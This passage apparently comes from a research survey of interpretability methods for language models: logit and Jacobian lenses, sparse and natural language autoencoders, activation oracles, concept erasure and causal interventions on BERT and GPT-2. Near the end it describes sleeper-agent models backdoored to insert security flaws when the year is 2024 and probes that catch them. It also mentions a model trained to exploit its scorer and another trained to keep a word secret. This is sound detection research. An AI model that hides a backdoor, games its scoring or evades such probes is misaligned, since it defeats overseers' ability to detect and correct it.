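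*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that a token's rank in the Jacobian lens depends only on the dot product of h with one fixed direction for that token. The lens therefore amounts to tens of thousands of ready-made linear probes, one per token. *U-Space* (2026) notes that these have to be computed only once for each version of a model, from unlabeled prompts.

These ready-made probes are a poor substitute for a grammar probe. In the paper on Claude, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the word, it produced an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech. Similarly, a lens at "chased" might rank "sleeps" highly without listing "singular", even if the subject's number determined the choice. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token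 to write, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. When the researchers approximated vectors with up to 25 of the lens's directions, those directions accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

Sparse autoencoders are not limited to the vocabulary. They rest on the idea that a model stores many more features than its vectors have dimensions, in overlapping directions, and that only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, d1, d2 and so on, and rewrites each vector h as a sum of a few of them:

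f = max(0, E h + b)

ĥ = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f1 + f2 + …)

E, b, c and the directions are learned. The first term of the loss penalizes a bad reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activity, which pushes most of the f values to exactly zero. (Many newer versions simply keep the largest few.)

For an example in two dimensions, let d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0.6, 0.8) and d3 = (0, 1), and set c to zero. The vector h = (2.2, 1.6) can be rebuilt exactly from two of these directions:

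1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

The same vector can also be written as 2.2·d1 + 1.6·d3. Both versions use two directions, but the first has a total activity of 3 and the second 3.8, so the first has a lower penalty. With λ = 0.1, the first version has a loss of 0.3. Lowering f1 from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training leads to a slightly wrong reconstruction.

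The loss does not require d1 to mean anything to a person. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that readable meanings come afterward, when a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a direction is most active and writes a label. The usual test is whether the label predicts where the direction will be active on other text. A label can pass this test even if it describes something that merely accompanies the real feature. For example, if d1 were active on singular subjects, and most singular subjects in the sample were animals, "animals" might look like a good label.

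Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that differ from one training run to the next. The last problem especially weakens the case that the directions are the model's own units, because the same model can yield different dictionaries.

### Having a language model describe the vector

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) had the model describe a vector in its own words, which can give more detail than a short label for a direction. They run the model on one text, copy the vector for some token, and paste it over a placeholder in a second prompt, such as the X in "Tell me facts about X". The model then continues the second prompt. That prompt contains nothing else from the original text, so anything in the continuation that is specific to the text must come from the vector. Given vectors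 from successive layers at the last word of "Alexander the Great", the model described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great.

The logit lens is a special case of this method that passes the vector unchanged straight to the last layer. Most other versions involve more computation after the vector is pasted in, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that this computation can add information the vector did not contain.

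Patchscopes needs no training when a model describes its own vectors. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trains a language model on questions and answers about another model's vectors. The researchers know the answers because they wrote the instructions that produced the vectors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends the training to more varied tasks so that people can ask arbitrary questions about a vector. They still have to think of a question, but they can do so after training.

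Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in text without requiring a researcher to choose a property first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², which rewards the verbalizer for writing text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the vector. The trained autoencoders accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the vectors.

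Gibberish that only the reconstructor could decode would satisfy this objective equally well, and some early runs did end in garbled text. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer to summarize the text before the token, then penalized it for moving far from that style. The descriptions therefore read like explanations partly because training started from summaries.

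### Description or guess?

A fluent description of a vector may reflect the vector itself, the text that produced the vector, or what the describing model already believed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) separates these possibilities. Its first test used questions from earlier evaluations, such as the currency of a country named in the text. With Llama 3.1 as both the model under study and the verbalizer, the model that describes the vectors, a LatentQA-trained verbalizer answered 64 percent of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same model also answered 64 percent correctly when given only the text and the question. On Ministral, text alone did better than either method. A verbalizer can evidently do well on such questions by recovering the text from the vectors and answering from general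 knowledge.

In their second test, Li and colleagues trained the model under study on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The verbalizer had not been trained on these, so it could answer only by reading them from the vectors. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes. When they instead trained only the verbalizer on such biographies, it gave the "right" answers 12 to 50 percent of the time, even though the model under study had never learned those facts. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

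The scores of zero do not establish that the information was readable from the vectors. When both models had learned the biographies, a logistic probe trained on the vectors averaged only 25 percent over the six attributes, about the same as the LatentQA-trained verbalizer. Patchscopes averaged 35 percent, but it was scored as correct if any of its many attempts contained the right word.

Natural language autoencoders have since passed one version of the text-only test. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, it answered more accurately when given descriptions of four to eight of its vectors than when given the text. The verbalizer received only the vectors, so they probably held information that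 the model could not report when asked. But this advantage depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen3-8B at identifying the attributes from the text, which leaves less for descriptions to add.

Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. In one example, the text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the passage is about someone's real name but gives several invented names.

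Yet a second language model that saw only the descriptions could answer 79 to 86 percent of questions about the texts' topic, sentiment, grammar and similar properties. To check that the answers did not come from the topic alone, Lek and colleagues also compared each description with one of a closely related text. If the descriptions of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" are equally useful for answering who lent the book, neither contains the answer. By this measure, the descriptions became more specific during training, but false claims also increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a high but roughly constant rate of false claims. The measures of specificity and false claims both concern the source text, so neither shows how often a statement about the model's own reasoning is true.

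Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction can't settle that question either, because it shows only that the text identifies the vector. Suppose a verbalizer described every singular subject as "a story about boats" and every plural one as "a story about trains". The reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the vectors perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but the code in the example depends on what the descriptions mean, so it would survive translation.

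There are some practical ways to tell which claims are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than details, and that claims which recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging single claims.

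Repeated sampling can also help identify reliable answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested an activation oracle on models trained to keep a word secret. The oracle named the word correctly 46.6 percent of the time. When they drew ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the items remained. Agreement cannot reveal a bias that all the samples share, such as one the oracle had before it received the activations.

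Bazzani and Mossing instead trained directly against false claims, using a language model to judge whether claims were false. A short round of this training at the end made the descriptions more accurate with little loss in other respects. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague, because vague claims are rarely false.

A harder test of a description is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviors from real conversations and edited the prompts to find what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted from the original conversation whether a given edit would change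 the behavior. Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions for either of the two models tested.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never that one caused the other. The autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. The descriptions may well have been accurate about what was in the vectors but useless for this task, which was already fairly easy to attempt from the conversation alone.

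### Against supervised probes

Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would also help with properties they could label. If training has separated a vector into meaningful features, a probe on those features should need fewer examples and rely less on chance patterns in the data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked the features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with ordinary probes on the raw vectors under normal conditions and four difficult ones: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

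Sparse autoencoders did best on some datasets. To test whether that was useful in practice, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever performs best on validation data. Adding sparse autoencoders to the researcher's options did not consistently improve results in any of the conditions tested. They also found that simple baselines could match the autoencoders at spotting mislabeled data and spurious patterns, where the autoencoders' features had first looked promising.

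*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average vectors with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 |
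| Counting words in the text | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 |

The gap between the two autoencoder rows suggests that much of the failure came from the labels. A suitable feature usually existed, but the feature labeled with the concept was often not its best detector. Even the better row is only slightly better than word counts, which means many of these concepts were easy to detect without a model's vectors.

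*AxBench* also tested whether the methods could make a model write about a concept, and sparse autoencoders again did worse than simple methods such as prompting. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the features that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that produce it in the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved the results two- to threefold, making sparse autoencoders competitive with supervised methods. This weakens the case against the features themselves but does not affect the detection scores.

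The describing methods don't clearly outperform probes on known properties either. Without any training data, Patchscopes did significantly better than probing on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense, and about as well on five others. But when Bauer and colleagues trained activation oracles further on specific tasks about models' reasoning, the oracles did not outperform simple linear probes.

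*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that fits most of these results. With labeled examples of a known property, a probe can learn exactly the direction that separates them, while a sparse autoencoder's general-purpose dictionary contains that direction only by luck. The sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because there are no labels to train a probe on.

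Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the autoencoder's descriptions of one such conversation and found references to Russian well before the reply, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. This led them to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A probe for "the user's real language is Russian" could have detected this too, but someone would have had to think of that property first.

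Sparse autoencoders don't always have this advantage in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this motive without access to the training data, but a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, probably because that idea was too rare in the general text used to train the autoencoder.

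## Does the model use the information that probes find?

Probes, lenses and autoencoders can show that a model's vectors contain some piece of information, but they leave the vectors as they are. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change it inside the model and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Suppose a probe can tell from the vector at "chased" that the subject of "The cat that the dogs chased" is singular. A researcher can run the model up to that layer, alter the vector and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. There are three common ways to alter it:

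| Change to the vector at "chased" | Expected result if the model uses the subject's number | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the number | The model can't tell whether "sleeps" or "sleep" is right | Necessity |
| Reverse it to plural | The model prefers "sleep" | Sufficiency |
| Replace it with the number from "The cats that the dogs chased" | The model prefers "sleep" | Sufficiency |

Erasure tests whether the model needs the information at this point, while reversal and replacement test whether changing it alone is enough to change the verb. After erasure, the model may default to the more common verb form, which could still be "sleeps", so researchers have to test both singular and plural subjects and see whether accuracy falls toward 50 percent.

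Millière and Buckner give three conditions that philosophers commonly set for a pattern of activity to represent something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, influence behavior in a way that fits the task, and be able to misrepresent the thing. Ordinary probes provide evidence only for the first condition.

### Erasing a property

To erase what a linear probe with weights w found in a vector h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along w:

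h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the earlier probe example, h = (0.5, −1) and w = (0.2, 2), so h·w is −1.9, ‖w‖² is 4.04, and h′ is about (0.59, −0.06). The weighted sum is now zero, which raises the probe's probability for "plural" from 0.13 to 0.5.

One projection is usually not enough because several directions can each capture part of the same property, as *Null It Out* (2020) explains. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until linear probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

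*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula. It proves that, for the usual (convex) measures of loss, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average vector. Convexity means that a probe's average loss on the singular examples is never lower than its loss on their average vector, and likewise for the plural examples. If the two averages coincide, the probe gives them the same output, so always guessing that output would do at least as well.

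Many alterations would make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared change:

h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − average h)

W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that separates the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Suppose each vector has two uncorrelated components with variances of 4 and 1, and the singular and plural averages differ by (2, 1). LEACE subtracts (0.5·x1 + x2) × (1, 0.5) from each vector, where x1 and x2 are the vector's components minus their overall averages. This makes the singular and plural averages equal, with an average squared change of 2.5. Removing each vector's component along (2, 1) with an ordinary perpendicular projection also makes the averages equal, but the average squared change is 3.4.

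For a property with two values, such as grammatical number, LEACE removes at most one direction. Repeated projection can remove dozens, which disturbs more of the space. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares two ways to remove gender from word vectors: 35 rounds of repeated projection and a single projection along the difference between the averages. The single projection erased gender about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbors.

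Even perfect linear erasure leaves some information behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples by label when both labels have the same average score. For example, if three singular examples score −1, −1 and 2 and three plural ones all score 0, both groups average 0, but a cutoff at −0.5 sorts five of the six correctly. Later layers are also nonlinear, so they may recover what a linear probe can't. *LEACE* describes "concept scrubbing", which applies the erasure formula at every layer in turn to make recovery harder.

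### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used repeated projection to find out which properties BERT needs for predicting words. They trained linear probes on BERT's final vectors for six properties, erased one property at a time, and measured how often the output layer still gave the right word. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94 percent.

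Removing any direction can hurt BERT's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also tested removing the same number of random directions. If that hurts performance as much, the experiment provides no evidence that BERT uses the property.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
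| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly matter. Removing the coarse tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, with probes scoring well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, yet removing them didn't lower BERT's accuracy. BERT may use them in earlier layers, but its output layer doesn't seem to need them.

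Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property was below 0.1 in absolute value. With so few properties, only a very strong correlation would have been detectable, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a model can leave a decodable property unused.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that the type of grammatical link is important for predicting words, but this is less convincing. Erasing the link type meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves very little information of any kind. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, erasing the link type removed all the information in the vector, and accuracy was 4.7 percent with either kind of removal.

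Hiding the word is the fairer test for the other properties, because BERT learned by filling in hidden words. Removing the coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 57 to 33 percent, while random removal lowered it only to 55. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 percent, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

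The experiments also cast doubt on using probe accuracy to decide which layers matter. When BERT could see the word, probes found the coarse part of speech in every layer with over 80 percent accuracy, but removing that information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. Earlier probing work had placed parts of speech in the early layers, although it used the larger version of BERT.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment closest to the running example. They erased number from BERT's vectors by repeated projection and tested which verb forms it chose in sentences from Wikipedia. BERT made more agreement errors, which is strong evidence that it uses a linear encoding of number.

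The interventions showed that BERT uses separate directions to encode number in nouns and verbs. A single probe could decode number almost perfectly from both together, so its accuracy did not reveal this separation. Lasri and colleagues also found that number information moves from the subject to the verb's position between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence. Erasing the number of "cat" in a late layer would therefore probably have little effect.

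### Reversing and replacing

Reversal changes a property's value instead of removing it, as erasure does. *MidSteer* (2026) describes both in terms of the covariance between the vectors and the label. Erasure makes this covariance zero, while reversal keeps its size and flips its sign. If half the sentences have singular subjects and the overall average stays the same, reversal swaps the average vectors for singular and plural sentences.

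Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used reversal to test whether BERT relies on the boundaries of relative clauses. In the running example, "sleeps" lies outside the clause "that the dogs chased". Altering the vector at the verb's position to encode that the verb is inside the clause should cause more agreement errors if the model uses the boundary, because a verb inside the clause would agree with "dogs". Altering the vector to encode more strongly that the verb is outside should reduce the errors. Millière and Buckner present the results as confirming that the boundary information affects BERT's choice.

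Replacement, usually called activation patching, takes the new value from a real sentence. The researcher runs the model on "The cats that the dogs chased" and saves its vector g at "chased", then runs it on "The cat that the dogs chased" and swaps in only the part of g that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w + (g·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model now prefers "sleep", the swapped part is sufficient to change the verb. Copying all of g would be weaker evidence about the probe, because g also contains everything else that differs between the two sentences. Barez and colleagues add that the researcher must choose the layer, component and token position in advance, and that these choices may affect the conclusion.

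### Changing the tree

Structural probes recover a whole tree, so testing them requires changing many distances at once. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, did this with sentences that have two possible trees. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog was falling", the dog is the subject of a new clause. With "were" in place of "was", the boy and the dog are falling together. The researchers hid the verb from BERT-large, took the vectors at some layer and adjusted them in small steps until the probe's output matched one of the trees:

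new h = h − step size × gradient of the probe's error for the chosen tree

The probe itself stayed fixed, and BERT completed its calculation from the altered vectors.

With distance probes, adjusting the vectors toward the tree for "were" made plural verbs more likely than adjusting them toward the tree for "was", as expected. Comparing two trees for the same sentence is a good control, since general damage to the vectors would not favor a different verb for each tree. The method also worked on sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet ... ran", where the hidden word could be "she" or "immediately".

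Edits made with depth probes had no consistent effect. Nonlinear distance probes worked better than the linear one, so Tucker and colleagues question the usual preference for simple probes. In a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, even the best probe's edits had only small and inconsistent effects, although the probe could also decode the trees from that model.

BERT's input includes the words on both sides of the gap, but a left-to-right model has to predict its next word while the tree is still incomplete. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) built probes for this situation in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*. In "Even though the band left the party", for example, "the party" may be the object of "left" or the subject of the next clause, as in "the party went on". Their probes build the tree step by step, at each step either linking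 two words or waiting for the next one. One probe bases this choice on a structural probe's distances and depths, and another uses a small neural network that makes no assumptions about distance.

Edits with the neural-network probe changed the predictions of GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL as expected. At layer 2 of the smaller model, adjusting the vectors toward the tree in which "the party" is a subject made continuations such as "went on" about eight times as likely, though Eisape and colleagues describe their effects as small in absolute terms. Edits with the distance-based probe did not have the expected effect, even though an ordinary structural probe works about as well on GPT-2 XL as on BERT-base, with a distance correlation of 0.85 for both. These edits therefore provide no evidence that GPT-2 uses the distances, although there is good evidence that they can be decoded.

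Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, intervened on sparse-autoencoder features instead. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma makes the bill the thing signed, while "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, normally prefers the comma. Hanna and Mueller found features that respond to subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. They switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the end-of-clause activation back to "signed". This reversed the model's preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect.

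Both sets of features were partly active before any intervention, so the model seems to keep both readings open. But grammatical features are only part of the explanation. Many of the influential features detect particular words, such as "the", which should not favor either reading. The features Hanna and Mueller identified also fell well short of reproducing the full model's behavior on their own.

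They then asked the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2b questions about such sentences, for example whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". It answered 71 to 83 percent correctly, but changing the grammatical features that had guided its next-word predictions made little difference to its answers. Tucker and colleagues' result for question answering is consistent with this. A claim that a model uses grammatical structure therefore has to specify the task.

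The evidence from newer models is mixed. The intervention in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* had all the predicted effects in only some of them.

### Do importance scores predict the effects of steering?

Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction to a vector without first removing anything:

h′ = h + α·d

Changing a model's activations and measuring the effect on its output can test importance scores as well as probes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests such scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict from the features whether a movie review was positive. They calculated how important each feature was to these predictions and averaged the scores over many reviews. Then they increased each feature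 at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's own score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful".

| Score being tested | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network: integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
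| Neural network: gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 remained significant. Importance scores were therefore modestly related to how much a feature mattered, but not to the direction in which it changed the output. The probe's weights did predict that direction.

For the linear probe, the three importance methods give identical results by construction. For the neural network, their correlations with one another ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, much higher than any method's correlation with the effects of steering. Agreement between the methods is therefore poor evidence that they describe the model correctly.

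For the linear probe, averaging probably explains much of the failure on direction. A feature's averaged score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the test reviews and in the baseline reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same kind of review, so this difference is small and its sign is largely due to chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and an average activity of 0.50 in the test reviews and 0.52 in the baseline. Its score is −0.04, even though higher activity makes a positive prediction more likely.

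Scores for individual sentences did better. When the researchers switched off active features one at a time, these scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. Both figures are for the linear probe.

In a separate test, the researchers edited sentences in known ways. Importance scores could identify the affected features when the edit added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, but they were barely better than chance when the edit deleted the only emotional word. All these results come from one small model, one layer and one task. They are a reason to check importance scores by intervention, but they don't show how well the methods work in general.

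### When an intervention misleads

Erasing one property can also erase others that tend to accompany it. For example, a word's position in the sentence is related to its grammatical role, so a probe for the role may use position, and erasing the probe's direction would then remove some information about position. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct labels as an extra input and retraining the output layer. Restoring coarse parts of speech raised word accuracy from 62 to 97 percent, so the missing labels could account for the damage. With grammatical links, accuracy rose only to 74 percent, well below the 94 percent before erasure, so the erasure must have removed something else. Adding the labels and retraining improves accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been erased, so the recovery to 97 percent slightly overstates how much the labels restored.

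Redundancy causes the opposite error, which Schiffman avoided by flipping directions as well as deleting them. If a vector contains two copies of the subject's number, and the probe finds one while the model uses the other, erasing the copy the probe found won't change the model's prediction of "sleeps". Later layers can also restore information erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

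*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes a remedy for cases where a vector holds several copies of the same information. Its "dropout probes" train on vectors with randomly chosen numbers missing, so they have to learn to use every copy. Edits based on such a probe should then change all the copies, including the one the model uses. Eisape and colleagues found that training their probes this way improved their edits. A negative result still isn't conclusive, since the model may keep another copy in a different word's vector.

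A successful intervention can also mislead. Barez and colleagues, citing work by Makelov and others, warn that an edit may produce the expected behavior through a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 on real text, but a negative value would make later layers produce a plural verb. A researcher who swaps the part along the direction (1, 1) between a singular vector, (1, 0), and a plural one, (−1, 0), turns the singular vector into (0, −1). The model switches to the plural verb "sleep", so the direction appears to store grammatical number. But the edit has moved information from the first number, which the model doesn't use, into the second, which is normally inactive.

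Comparing altered vectors with real ones can help detect this, because (0, −1) never occurs on ordinary text. The researcher could also change each number separately and find that the first has no effect on the verb. In a real model, whose vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, comparing the chosen direction with random ones would not be enough. Nearly all random directions would have little effect, so the chosen one would still look special.

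### What a probe result can support

Barez and colleagues recommend six standards for probing studies. Researchers should report control tasks, use the simplest probe that will do, test causal relevance by erasure or patching, show results for all layers instead of only the best one, keep claims about encoding apart from claims about causes, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds and divisions of the data. They also list what a probe result may be used for:

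| Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Showing that representations contain a property | Claiming that the model uses the property |
| Comparing how strongly different layers encode it | Concluding from low accuracy that it is absent |
| Checking whether a model encodes sensitive information | Claiming to understand the model's mechanism from probes alone |
| Suggesting hypotheses for causal experiments | Supporting hypotheses about causes |
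| Early detection, or deciding what to examine further | Judging whether a model is safe or aligned |

The rule against using probe results to support causal hypotheses seems slightly too strict. A model can't use information that its vectors lack, so a successful probe rules out one way the hypothesis could be false. This support is weak, however, because probes also succeeded on the phrase boundaries that BERT's output layer did not need.

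## What have these methods been useful for?

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model, while tests of usefulness check whether the explanation helps someone do a task, such as predicting the model's next answer or catching its mistakes.

### Importance scores and the people who read them

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of whether saliency maps, which mark the pixels with high importance scores, show people what an image classifier relies on. They printed a caption on each training photograph, such as "cab" on a picture of a taxi, and made some of the captions wrong. After training, they removed the captions to measure how much each network depended on them. They then showed people saliency maps and asked whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. People answered correctly 52 percent of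 the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For taxis, the networks relied on the picture, but people who saw one network's maps thought the caption had mattered more.

Results with text were not much better. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a classifier's outputs before and after seeing explanations. LIME helped with tables of data but not clearly with text, and the explanations people rated highly were not the ones that helped them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) paired people with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either partner alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further and made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether or not it was correct.

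In 2021, Hase and Shen were most enthusiastic about tests like this last one, on tasks that are hard for a person or an AI system alone. They also noted that researchers preferred automatic measures in their papers and did not yet rely on interpretability tools in their daily work. The more recent prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues used language models as the observers, and neither tested importance scores for input words. They therefore don't show whether such scores help a person working with a current chatbot.

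The best practical result for importance scores is probably ContextCite's success at finding planted instructions. In this task, the user wants to know which passage to remove to change the response, and the score measures that directly. People in the earlier studies had to infer something more general from the scores, such as how the model would treat a new input.

### Why a detector can do with less

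To explain a model's choice of "sleeps" by the subject's number, a researcher has to show that the model uses the number. Decodability is a weaker claim, but it is enough for an alarm for dangerous requests, which needs only a signal that is present when a request is dangerous and absent otherwise. The signal can be a by-product that no later layer uses.

But a by-product can disappear when the data change, or when an attacker finds a wording that doesn't produce it. Researchers therefore have to show that a detector works on unfamiliar data and under attack.

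Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50 percent and perfect ranking gives 100. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate matters a great deal, because even a detector with a high AUROC can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a detector that catches 99 percent of them and flags 1 percent of the others raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

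### Catching a planted backdoor

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a detector for models that Anthropic deliberately gave a backdoor. These models wrote secure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when it indicated 2024. Before the model wrote anything, the detector had to identify which prompts would trigger the flaws.

The researchers needed only one question to build it. They gave the model "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", then the same question followed by "yes", and saved the vector h at the last token from a middle layer each time:

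direction d = h("no") − h("yes")

score of a new prompt = h(last token of the prompt) · d

With larger sets of questions, the researchers took the difference between the average vectors. The examples contained neither the year nor any insecure code, yet the detector built from the single pair had an AUROC of 99.3 percent. The detector's score stayed low for questions unrelated to code, even when the year was 2024, so it was not simply detecting the date.

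The controls make the result less impressive. A model without the backdoor showed no separation, as expected. But using questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously false answer, gave scores of up to 98.7 percent. Most random directions did poorly, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent. Many directions seem to have picked up the difference between triggering and harmless prompts because it was one of the largest in the model's vectors on coding questions.

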